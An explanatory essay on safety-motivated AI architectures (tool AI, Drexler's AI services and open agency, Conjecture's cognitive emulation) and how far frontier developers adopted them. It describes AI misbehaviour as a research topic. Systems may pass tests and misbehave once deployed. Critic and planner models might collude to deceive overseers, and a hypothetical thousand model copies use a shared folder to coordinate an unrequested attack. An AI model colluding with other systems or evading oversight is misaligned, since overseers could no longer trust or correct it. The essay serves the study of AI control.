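# AI architectures proposed for safety and how far mainstream AI adopted them

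## What the proposals were alternatives to, and how adoption can be measured

Since 2012, researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI have proposed several alternative architectures. Architecture here means the overall arrangement of a system: which parts it has, where its abilities come from, and how much it does without asking anyone. Over the same years, the companies that train the most capable general models, known as frontier developers, settled on one broad approach and scaled it up. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the proposals were not widely adopted. Some of the properties they were meant to provide appeared in commercial products anyway, and judging whether the proposals contributed takes care.

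### The mainstream path

Developers train a general model to acquire its abilities rather than writing them by hand. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts slightly each time the network gets an example wrong. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model mostly learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They also estimated that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular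 task.

Further training gives it one. In reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't. When the reward is based on people's preferences between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it did much to turn text predictors into chat assistants. More recently, developers have added rewards for outputs that a computer can check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. They have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with mathematics and code. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages of training and from using more computing power when the model runs.

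The model that answers questions in a chat window can also run as an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. Developers add software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The user states a goal, and the model plans, acts, looks at the result and acts again, with much less human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026, describes the deployment of agents as a major industry focus of the past year.

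Mainstream AI developers pretrain a model on broad data, train it further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, and release it as an assistant or an agent. Conjecture, an AI company that wanted to move away from this approach, described it in *Cognitive Emulation* as "big pretrained models + finetuning + RL + other junk."

### What worried the proposers

Developers can shape a network's behaviour through training without knowing what goal it has learned. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that goal can differ from what the developer wants. The developer may specify the wrong goal, because it is hard to write down exactly what one wants. Or the developer may specify the right goal, and the system may learn a different one that earned the same reward in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues,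 2025) calls these problems goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Misgeneralisation is particularly hard to catch by testing, because the system behaves as intended throughout training and safety tests and misbehaves only once it is in use.

Another, more ordinary weakness of tests is that they can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

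A system with the wrong goal would be a nuisance if it could only translate French. It is more worrying if it can do nearly everything and its makers can't list its abilities in advance. Conjecture complained that the regular improvement of models with size doesn't predict which abilities will appear, and that people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after OpenAI had released it. A developer therefore can't tell when a harmless system has become dangerous. Drexler (2019) approached generality differently in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objecting to the habit of picturing advanced AI as one mind-like agent that improves itself. He was much less bothered by opaque networks than Conjecture was, and he thought reinforcement learning fitted his own picture well enough.

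Whether a program carries out actions itself also matters for safety. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He described a program that calculates which action would score best on some measure. The program can then either show the result to a person, with the alternatives and likely consequences, or carry out the action. Google Maps shows a route, and the driver is free to ignore it. Karnofsky called a program that only shows its results a tool and thought it far safer than an agent, which acts on them.

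Bengio and colleagues, writing about Scientist AI thirteen years later, added that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running and gain power, because both help it achieve that goal. Their case rests on the precautionary principle that people should look for another approach before going ahead if the harm could be extreme and nobody can estimate its probability. They didn't claim to know how likely a catastrophe was. A reader who rejects the principle can accept most of their technical points and still see no need for a new architecture.

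### What counts as an alternative architecture

An alternative architecture is a proposal to build advanced AI on a different design from the mainstream one because its proponents expect that design to be safer. Engineers often use "architecture" to mean how the parts of a neural network are connected, but a new arrangement adopted to save computing power does not qualify here, since safety is not the reason for it.

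Most safety research doesn't qualify either, because it takes the mainstream path as given. The first of five core assumptions in Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that frontier AI will keep developing within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. Human feedback training, which frontier developers adopted, is a safety method of this sort. So is the method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic documents to the ordinary pretraining data and needs no new algorithm or architecture. As a rough test, a safety measure is a technique rather than an alternative architecture if removing it would leave an ordinary frontier model.

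The test is less clear for proposals that come in both a full version, which would replace the mainstream model, and a partial version, which would sit beside it. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help human scientists, but they also offer it as a guardrail, a separate system that checks what somebody else's agent is about to do. A company that used only the guardrail would still be following the mainstream approach. Using part of a proposal counts as adoption, but of something much smaller than its proposers had in mind.

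The main proposals, in order of date:

- May 2012: tool AI, from Karnofsky.
- January 2019: AI services, from Drexler, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.
- Early 2023: open agency, also from Drexler.
- February 2023: cognitive emulation, from Conjecture.
- May 2024: guaranteed safe AI, from Dalrymple and colleagues, as a name for a family of research plans, some of them several years older.
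- February 2025: Scientist AI, from Bengio and colleagues.

Karnofsky and Drexler made their proposals when there was hardly an industry built on the pretrained language models they now seem to oppose, so neither was asking an industry to abandon such models. Karnofsky was arguing with the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected advanced AI to be an agent maximising some fixed measure of value. He thought tools should be the default expectation because practically all software already worked that way. Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. By the time of the proposals from 2023 onwards, the language model industry had products, customers and a great deal of money already committed.

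### Safety cost

A safer design usually has a safety cost, which is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing it. The literature mostly calls this the alignment tax or safety tax. Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early assistants, divided it into performance, development effort and delay in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He also suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computing power the safer model needs to match its rival. If it has to make two attempts at every task to do so, the tax is 100 per cent.

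Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained on human feedback, had cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The process took about nine months the first time and could later produce a good model within three. He thought that even a 10 per cent loss of performance might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch supplier easily. His example was the image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with more conservative restrictions than its competitors had and which was used less. He added that this was only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Safety training can also improve a product, as it did for the majority of OpenAI's customers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

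Researchers usually measure the performance part by testing one model twice. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives the definition for reasoning ability. Write J(θ₀) for the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) for its score afterwards. The change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and if Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the tax. A model that solved 70 problems in a hundred before and 63 after would have paid seven points.

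Whether such a drop is inevitable remains open. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that reasoning training made models less safe, and that safety training then restored the safety but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The paper compared two sets of safety data, and the one that restored more safety also lowered accuracy more. It calls the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only for one procedure, in which safety training follows reasoning training. *SAVeR²* itself describes a method meant to avoid the loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, seems right to conclude that the evidence so far is a reason to measure safety and usefulness together but does not justify assuming that usefulness must suffer.

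All this work concerns techniques and is hard to apply to architectures. A technique can be tested against θ₀, the same model before treatment, but an alternative architecture has no such baseline. It has to be built, brought to a comparable level of development and compared with a mainstream model that has had far more money spent on it. If it does worse, the cause could be the design or the budget. The proposers differed widely in how much they expected to sacrifice. Conjecture conceded that its path to general AI was slower. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that their approach could plausibly remain competitive with systems that lack guarantees. Drexler argued that there was no sacrifice, because single general agents offered no compelling value.

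*Alignment Pretraining* adds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method when it is simple to implement and reduces general capability only slightly. A method that fits into existing training therefore has an advantage even before its performance is measured, because a new architecture would require the developer to replace all or much of the training process. Leike thought a large performance penalty might be tolerable in one setting, AI systems that do safety research, because they have no customers to lose. He thought running such a system with ten or even a hundred times the compute could be acceptable in some circumstances.

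### Five questions to ask of each proposal

People other than a proposal's authors can adopt it in research, funding, products or training. These are very different degrees of success, and five questions distinguish them.

1. Was it built? A running system with the property that defines the proposal counts. A paper doesn't, and neither does a demonstration of one component.
2. Was it measured against mainstream systems? That takes the same tasks and published results, since a design that beats only its own earlier version has told nobody what the safety costs.
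3. How was it funded? The source matters as well as the sum, because a charity, a government and an investor who expects a product will each keep a project alive on different terms.
4. Did a frontier developer use it, in a product or in training a model? Praise, a citation or a shared co-author falls short of use.
5. If its properties became standard, was the proposal the cause?

The question about cause is the hardest, because a company can build what a researcher proposed for unrelated reasons. Suppose a researcher argues in 2020 that every AI assistant should keep a full log of its actions, so that a human overseer can catch a dangerous plan early. In 2024 a software company ships an assistant with such a log because its engineers wanted it for finding bugs and its corporate customers wanted it for settling billing disputes. None of them had heard of the researcher. The product would have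 been the same without the paper, even though comparing the two would suggest that industry had adopted a safety idea.

Details can sometimes help distinguish between the two explanations. If the company has also made it impossible for the assistant to edit its own log, the safety motive becomes more likely, because oversight needs that protection and billing hardly does. Dated design documents or an engineer's account of where the idea came from would also help. The best evidence is a decision where the two motives favor different choices, such as whether to keep everything or only what the invoices require when storage gets expensive. Even then, the answer may be a matter of degree, because a proposal can bring forward by a year or two something that would have happened anyway.

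Drexler's case shows how hard it is to distinguish adoption from accurate prediction. Four years after his report, he wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that its abstract model "fits today's reality quite well", although the technology was very different from what he had anticipated. But he had offered the model partly as a description of where AI development was already heading and partly as advice. If the description came true, he deserves credit as a forecaster, but that doesn't show that anybody took his advice.

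It is just as possible to make the opposite mistake and miss real influence. Bengio and colleagues note in the international report that outsiders know little about how companies develop most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. An engineer at a frontier developer could have borrowed from one of these proposals without saying so in public, so the lack of a visible link is only weak evidence that the proposal had no influence.

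## AI as a set of services: Drexler's proposal and the agents that followed

Tool AI is the oldest and simplest of the proposals. In Karnofsky's 2012 essay, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity P. The only difference is that the tool then reports the result, while the agent acts on it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these two steps in almost all modern software, so they can nearly always choose the tool version. For example, Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could display its top answers with a score beside each.

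Neither step of the tool version instructs the program to increase P in the world. A tool may misunderstand the question and rank a bad answer first, but it has no reason to trick anyone into accepting it. *Tools versus agents*, a response to the essay, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. A tool would list both, and a person would choose. Karnofsky also hoped that a very capable tool could help researchers work out how to make agents safe.

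A lot then depends on the summary. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relays researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that the summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present the plan in its most attractive light. People can easily reject a listed option that would kill everybody, but they would find it harder to reject a cure whose bad side effect is described on page 400.

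### General capability without a general agent

Drexler's 2019 report covers more ground. To explain how superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might come about without a self-improving agent, Drexler started from how engineers actually produce AI systems, which is by research and development. He argued as follows:

- As AI advances, it can gradually automate and speed up any human task.
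- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- So AI can gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

If that is right, AI can speed up its own progress without any system modifying itself. One program proposes a better training method, another tests it, and the developer uses the result in the next generation of products. The feedback runs through the whole research process, where people can inspect the steps. When Drexler wrote, programs were already searching for better network designs, though people still had to define the set of designs to search.

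This research produces services, each of which performs a bounded task. Drexler's favourite example is translation. Knowing history, chemistry and psychology makes a translator better, so a superb one would know an enormous amount about the world, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. He argued that strong optimisation for that job narrows a system, because training for quality and efficiency penalises any computation spent on something else. In his view, a well-optimised component would have no computation to spare for planning to take over the world.

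This argument is persuasive for a short task that the system repeats millions of times, but weaker for long and varied work, where planning, acquiring resources and avoiding interruption may all help with the task. Misgeneralisation also remains a problem, since a system can learn the wrong goal without wasting any computation in training.

A large enough collection of services would amount to general intelligence if it included the service of building new services. Drexler (2019) makes this point in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, by saying that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the role that "general" plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

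The report also sketches how such a collection might find the right service for a request. Engineers would represent each task and each service as a vector, a long list of numbers, arranged so that similar things point in similar directions. For a request q and a service k, the usual measure of closeness is

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A dispatcher sends the request to the service with the highest score. Drexler imagined services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A request to translate a Danish patent would land on the translation tile, near the one for patent search. If a request fell into a gap between tiles, the dispatcher would pass it to a slower and more expensive service that develops new services.

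Drexler's proposal includes agents, which he described in a 2018 talk as useful products that provide particular services. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent whose job is to drive, and a separate development process improves it using data from the whole fleet. He thought nobody needed an agent that had open-ended goals and also contained the machinery for redesigning itself.

Drexler applied his proposal to a standard worry, that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. He replied that biomedical research consists of very different jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients. Law and professional rules already require human oversight of several of these jobs. He found it hard to imagine developers training one generic system to do them all as a single task.

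Drexler warned that AI services could give bad actors new powers and help someone build the kind of agent he considered unnecessary. Connected services might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought developers would probably build general agents eventually unless someone actively prevented it.

### Repairing a fault in an open agency

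Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* starts instead from language models, which produce many different outputs from one prompt, most of which users discard. It proposes organising complex work in a similar way. Several models generate plans, other models criticise and compare them, and people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results. David Dalrymple's similarly named Open Agency Architecture is a different design, which falls under guaranteed safe AI.

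Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. An engineer describes the fault to three models and adds that nobody may alter past payment records. One model proposes disabling the payment button after the first click. Another proposes giving every order a unique number, so that the server rejects a second charge for the same order. The third proposes leaving the payment page unchanged and running a program every night to refund apparent duplicates.

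Separate models then criticize the plans. One runs a simulation and finds that disabling the button doesn't help when the connection drops and the browser resends the request. Another finds that the nightly program would refund customers who meant to buy the same thing twice. A third finds no fault in the order-number plan itself but reports that the database change it requires could slow the shop for several minutes. The engineer reads the plans and criticisms, chooses order numbers and schedules the change for 4 a.m.

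A coding agent that did not help write the plan receives a copy of the program, permission to edit two files and a 40-minute limit. It has no access to real payment data. Another agent releases the repaired version to one per cent of customers, and a monitor counts duplicate charges and failed payments. If failed payments rise, the release stops and the problem goes back to the engineer with the new evidence.

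A mainstream coding agent can do all of this alone. It reads the fault report, plans a fix, edits the files, runs the tests and may release the result, and the engineer may look at the finished change. This is quicker and usually fine, but if the model's plan is bad, the same model also evaluates it and carries it out. In the open agency, the plan would have to pass review by critics and a person before a different system carried it out. It would also have to be written clearly enough for that system to follow, so people could read it too.

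Drexler stressed that these are roles, and that one very capable model could in principle fill all of them. This is a considerable change from the specialised networks of 2019. Much of the safety now comes from limits on what each participant may see and do, so the models only have to do roughly what people intend most of the time. He had in mind tasks like building a factory or developing a drug, and accepted that a single agent may be better for driving or board games, which need fast decisions.

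### The pressure to remove the human

Gwern thinks that arrangements with a person in the middle are unstable, for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that people are slow. If human checking takes up a share h of the total time, then even an infinitely fast AI cannot speed up the whole process by more than

1 / h.

If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading firm's delay, faster AI can at most double the firm's speed. A competitor without an overseer has no such limit, so the firm gains more from removing the overseer as the AI gets faster.

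People may also stop contributing anything to the machine's decisions. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs. Strong players originally chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Overseers in other jobs may lose their skills in the same way and end up approving whatever the machine proposes. Customers also usually want the result more than the advice. Someone using Google Maps, for example, would rather be at their destination.

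Gwern's technical argument is that acting makes a system better at thinking, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, look something up or spend longer on a hard problem. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering.

The proof assumes, as Gwern states, that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. It also compares only performance, so a buyer who cares about rare disasters might reasonably choose the weaker system. Gwern concedes that such fears, along with regulation, may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

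Drexler replied to the economic argument in his 2019 report. He agreed that AI would take over decisions where speed matters most, such as missile guidance and financial trading. But he argued that strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and that a system good enough to make them could equally well suggest several excellent options to a person. A strategy that people have approved can still include automatic responses. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy allows for a very rapid counterstrike. In the formula, h becomes small when a person approves a plan once rather than every step.

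This works for large decisions. It helps less with the thousands of medium-sized ones, such as software repairs, where each choice is too small for a committee and there are too many for one engineer to study properly. Much of the work that commercial agents do is of this kind.

Cost is another difficulty. One reader of the open agency essay estimated that consulting enough models would take 10 to 20 times the hardware needed for a single answer, which might be worthwhile where a company is liable for the damage. Another reader wondered what the design added to the ordinary practice of giving an organisation AI tools. Drexler had partly conceded this by writing that people often use AI this way already, but he claimed that the approach would still work with far more capable systems.

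Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the services model with Drexler over several months, called its ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical about many of its conclusions. Other critics argue that a collection of narrow services may be unable to do the hardest intellectual work. If one service is general enough to do it, probably the one that makes the plans, developers have to solve the whole problem of making a general system safe within that service. Drexler answers that the planner cannot act by itself and that critics review its plans alongside those of competing planners. This is a good answer as long as the critics are independent.

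Drexler's argument that general agents offer no compelling value is much stronger for society as a whole than for an individual owner. An agent that earns money with hardly any supervision could be extremely valuable to its owner, even if bounded services would serve the economy just as well. Drexler had named money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult problem.

### The forecasts against the systems of 2025 and 2026

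Drexler's forecast of specialised systems was wrong. In 2019 he found it difficult to imagine what a single system generalising across all human knowledge could mean. The general models of 2025 and 2026 each use one set of weights to translate, write programs, interpret pictures and answer medical questions. In his 2023 review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler admits that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He argues that general ability makes it easier to fill focused roles, since a prompt or some extra training can turn one model into a translator or a programmer.

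The original report had already defined services by what they do, whatever technology lies underneath. But it also expected separate systems partly because a single general one would be complex, and the 2023 review concedes that language models significantly weaken that argument. Using a general model for a narrow service also loses a safety benefit, because a general model assigned to translate may well be able to plan a cyberattack, which a network trained only to translate cannot do.

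Tool calls are the clearest success among Drexler's predictions. A tool call is a request from a model to another program, for example to search the web, run code or query a database. Drexler expected neural networks to use ordinary software for physical models and symbolic mathematics, through interfaces that would at worst resemble the ones people use. By 2025, leading models did this routinely, and some operated a computer through its normal screen and keyboard. But the model usually decides which tool to call and what to do next, so these systems are general agents surrounded by modular software, which is only part of what Drexler described.

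Developers have also built a modest version of his dispatcher. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons for longer. Drexler had predicted in 2023 that the best general language systems would use several models. But he originally described a great many specialised services, while GPT-5's router chose between a few general models, mainly according to how difficult the question was. The specialisation he admired in 2019, where parts of one network learn to handle different kinds of text, has also spread widely, but it happens inside a model and doesn't give people an extra point at which to intervene.

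Teams of subagents look most like an open agency. A lead agent divides a job into parts, gives each part to another agent and combines the results. Anthropic described such a system for research questions in June 2025. On the company's internal test, the system did about 90 per cent better than a single agent using the same model as the lead agent. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as an ordinary chat.

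This result supports Drexler's belief that complex work benefits from a division of labour, although it comes from one developer's test on one kind of task. It provides little evidence about the safety case, because although the labour was divided, a single lead agent chose the plan, assigned the work and judged the results. An open agency gives those powers to different systems and keeps the main choice for people.

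The claim that general agents would offer no compelling value is harder to judge. Developers now compete to sell agents, but this does not plainly refute the claim, because Drexler meant agents that modify themselves and have open-ended goals. A commercial coding agent works on a task the user sets, its weights normally stay fixed while it works, and the developer trains the next version separately. Drexler would have classed it as a service. Even so, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* accepts that general agents are probably easier to build than he had thought and that somebody is likely to build them.

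No frontier developer is known to have credited Drexler for any of these features, possibly because developers did not need his report to arrive at them. He took modular design from existing software engineering and expected developers to favour it because it was practical. An engineer who split a system into parts in 2025 could have learned to do so from the same tradition.

### Would separate systems work together against their overseers?

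The open agency depends on critics that expose bad plans. If the critics and planners cooperate to deceive people, adding more of them doesn't help. Drexler thought developers could prevent such collusion fairly easily. He wrote that collusion is easier among a few similar actors with shared histories and objectives, when it can survive some defections, and when the actors make repeated decisions that the others can observe. It is harder among many different actors who cannot see most of what the others do, especially if a single honest critic can defeat it.

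He therefore recommended systems with different knowledge, competing roles and no memory of earlier rounds. Each would see only the information relevant to its task. In the shop example, a critic trained separately from the planner would receive one plan, look for faults in it and keep no memory of it afterwards.

By contrast, a developer might run a thousand copies of one model on a security test, intending to keep them apart, but overlook a shared folder. The copies could then leave messages for one another there, and most of them could join an attack that nobody asked for.

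That would be coordination among agents that were supposed to be separate, but it wouldn't be the case Drexler described. Copies of one model have the same weights and training history, so they are likely to interpret a situation similarly and favour the same plan. Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that help collusion. The folder would let the copies see what others were doing, the attack could go ahead even if many of them took no part, and no copy would have the job of criticising the rest. On his account, only their number should make cooperation harder, so a thousand copies of a model may provide far less protection than a few systems that really differ.

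The overlooked folder shows a weaker part of Drexler's argument, his assumption that developers could control what information each system received. The 2023 review called communication among models strictly optional, but that is true only if the developer has closed every channel between them. A developer who wants independent critics therefore has to enforce their separation as well as design it.

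A fair test of Drexler's claim would pair a planner from one developer with critics trained by other developers, and reward the critics for finding real faults. The planner and critics might still miss some of the same faults, since they are trained on much of the same public text. Most subagent teams now on sale use models from a single company, often several copies of the same model.

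## Cognitive emulation: Conjecture's attempt to sell a bounded architecture

An open agency depends on how people divide work among AI systems, and it leaves the inside of each system as opaque as before. In February 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two of Conjecture's founders, proposed changing the inside as well. Their approach, cognitive emulation (CoEm), would build AI from human-like reasoning steps that people can follow and whose limits they know in advance. Conjecture then set out to build this architecture and sell it to businesses, which neither Karnofsky nor Drexler had attempted.

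### Reasoning in human-sized steps

Leahy and Alfour used chess to explain the idea. They wanted a system that plays well for the same reasons a person does. Such a system might reject a move because it loses a bishop in two turns, and a human player could check that reason on the board. A large neural network may reject the same move through billions of multiplications that nobody can interpret.

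Conjecture used "emulation" to mean copying human reasoning, whether a neural network or ordinary code carried it out. Each part only had to do what its description said, with nothing unexplained happening in the background. Readers may confuse the term with whole brain emulation, an older proposal to scan a particular person's brain and run the copy as software. People might trust that copy because they trusted the person and the scanner, but it would be as hard to read as a brain.

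Conjecture used the term "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, and accepted that a useful system would need some of it. It aimed to use as little as possible and to record where it was used. Leahy and Alfour compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory by default. A programmer who needs to switch off the protection must mark that section of the program as unsafe, so anyone looking for the cause of a crash knows where to start.

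They also wanted to keep abilities within the human range, because society has a lot of experience in managing human workers, and its laws and regulations assume that nobody is vastly more capable than everybody else. They didn't think people were especially good or stable. Under the test they proposed, replacing the people in a system with CoEms should not much change how the system behaves. For example, a CoEm that replaced a company's accounts department would fail if it found a way around the company's controls that no accountant could have found.

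Cognitive emulation has a smaller goal than making AI want what people want. In *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) distinguished control from alignment, which he thought nobody knew how to achieve. He used "control" to mean knowing what a system can and cannot do, and having it do exactly what people tell it to. A controlled system can still carry out a criminal's instructions, and Conjecture said its proposal did not solve misuse.

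Conjecture also hoped to use bounded systems to speed up alignment research before anyone deployed the first artificial general intelligence, but it admitted that its route was the slower one. It compared Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing. Deep Blue needed a lot of work by hand and was much weaker. Under cognitive emulation, developers would go back to doing more of the work by hand.

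### How Conjecture meant to build it

The 2023 proposal gave few technical details. A year later Leahy outlined the method. Developers break a mental task into primitive operations, make each one reliable, and combine them into larger tasks. The result is a hybrid of language models and ordinary software. To make the operations reliable, Conjecture used fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) and synthetic data (computer-generated training examples). The surrounding software controls the model's input and how its output is used.

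Suppose a customer writes to an insurer to cancel a policy. A general agent could read the letter, search the customer's records, calculate the refund and reply. In the kind of system Conjecture described, a model would only find the policy number in the letter, and ordinary code would check that the number exists. A model would then sort the letter into one of six request types. Code would look up the notice period and calculate the refund. A model would draft the reply, and code would block it if the refund amount differed from the calculated one.

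To train the model for the sorting step, the developer could generate 20,000 letters whose type is already known, including rude and confused ones, then train it on most of them and test it on the rest. If it often mistook complaints for cancellations, the developer could write more examples of that kind or split the step in two. When a customer gets the wrong refund, an auditor can find the step that failed, whereas with a general agent the auditor may have only the agent's own account of what it did.

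Leahy conceded that a CoEm might write worse poetry than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. But he claimed that it would always do ten simple tasks in order, and that if it could do a task once, it could do it any number of times without fault. He wrote that Conjecture's building blocks performed with "perfect accuracy".

### What a hundred steps demand

That claim matters because small errors add up quickly. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance that the whole job succeeds is

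P = pⁿ.

If each step of a 100-step job works 99 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 99 per cent of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine in a step's reliability allows a job about ten times as long. Conjecture's design offers two ways to make long jobs reliable without a perfect model. Developers can use ordinary code for most of the steps. If 90 of 100 steps are code that practically never fails, and the other ten use a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, the job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Developers can also check the model's answers. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the model then gets one more attempt,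 a step's failure rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. A job with all 100 steps using the model would then also succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often occur together. If one letter in a hundred is illegible and fails every step, while the rest pass them all, each step and the whole job succeed 99 per cent of the time. If each letter instead causes exactly one of the hundred steps to fail, steps still succeed 99 per cent of the time on average, but every job fails. Judging how good a system is therefore requires testing whole jobs as well as single steps.

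Leahy's claim about repetition is trivially true of a deterministic program that receives the same input again, but each of an insurer's letters is new. To be 95 per cent confident that a step fails less than once in 10,000 times, a tester needs about 30,000 varied examples without a failure. Leahy's post gave no error rates and described no such test. Conjecture may have had good private results, but outsiders could not tell perfect accuracy from a high score on easy cases.

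Accurate parts can also produce a wrong result together. Suppose a customer writes that a policy should end on 3/4/2024, meaning 3 April. The first step copies the date correctly. The next assumes that the month comes first, as in American dates, and correctly calculates a refund from 4 March. Each step would pass its own tests. To avoid this, the developer has to state exactly what every step passes to the next, and do so again whenever a step changes.

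The safety case also requires the limits on the parts to hold for the whole system, so that harmless operations don't add up to a dangerous ability. Reading a web page, writing a program and running it are each ordinary abilities, but software that has all three can do almost anything a computer can do. Conjecture hoped that people could keep track of such combinations because they would understand how the parts fitted together, but it published no general method for calculating what a combination could do.

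### Competing with models that kept improving

Leahy argued that CoEm was the AI businesses wanted to buy. He wrote that they wanted a system that followed instructions exactly, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". By then Conjecture was working with its first enterprise customers. The post did not include their names or what they paid.

He was probably right that businesses want reliability, but general models became more reliable too. Frontier developers now train models on checkable answers, which raises the same success rates that Conjecture wanted to raise by hand. If a general model's success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, its chance of completing a 100-step job without an error rises from 37 to 90 per cent, and the customer doesn't have to pay anyone to break the job into pieces. A general agent may also notice a mistake and go back, in which case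 one failed step no longer ruins the job.

Better language models could also improve Conjecture's systems, but those systems had less room to improve than general models did. A system that already completes 99 of every 100 jobs can gain only one more. As general models improved, a customer who had bought a CoEm because those models kept losing track of their tasks therefore had less reason to buy another.

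That left the limits and the readable steps, which are the reasons the proposal counts as a safer architecture. A bank with a strict auditor might pay for readable steps. It is harder to see why an insurer would pay extra for a claims system that cannot plan a cyberattack, since the insurer only asks it about claims and the danger the limit prevents falls mostly on other people. So even if Conjecture had sold a lot of software on its reliability, those sales would have been poor evidence of demand for bounded AI.

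### Tactics and the roadmap

In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap that made cognitive emulation the last of five phases. The company now used the term "cognitive software" for programs that do the kind of work a manager could describe on a sheet of paper and give to an intern. It argued that developers should design, test and maintain such programs with the same care that engineers take in aviation.

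The first phase was already a product called Tactics, an online platform that handled databases, logins and servers. Conjecture built it because its researchers had found that these slowed them down more than a lack of ideas did. A developer wrote a short program, or "tactic", and the platform made it available for other software to use. The tactic in Conjecture's demonstration was a single line that asked a language model for a random fluffy mammal.

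Programs on Tactics could use CTAC, a language that Conjecture had designed for the second phase and described as halfway between programming and prompting. CTAC was inspired by Ltac, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Ltac has a command that tries a step and restores the proof if the step fails. A similar command for language models would let a program discard a bad answer and everything that followed from it. Conjecture also had ideas for commands that would make a system examine its own recent work or turn a successful attempt into a reusable tactic. It called CTAC an early proof of concept that was far from complete.

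The public could try both, unlike most alternative architectures, but neither had much of the property that defined the proposal. Tactics made it easier to build applications on existing language models, but developers could use it to build opaque applications as easily as readable ones. Conjecture had internal debugging tools that might have helped, including programs for examining a network's internal activity, but said they weren't ready for wider release.

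The third phase was to combine many tactics without losing track of them. Conjecture's model for this was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing small programs. Voyager saved the programs that worked and built later ones out of them, so its abilities grew through a library of code that people could read, while the network stayed the same. Conjecture pointed out that the library began with sensible programs for making a chest or mining coal, but later contained one for catching exactly five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Such a library gets harder to understand as it grows, even though every program is readable. Conjecture regarded preventing this as the main problem of the phase, and thought that better tools and human review could do it.

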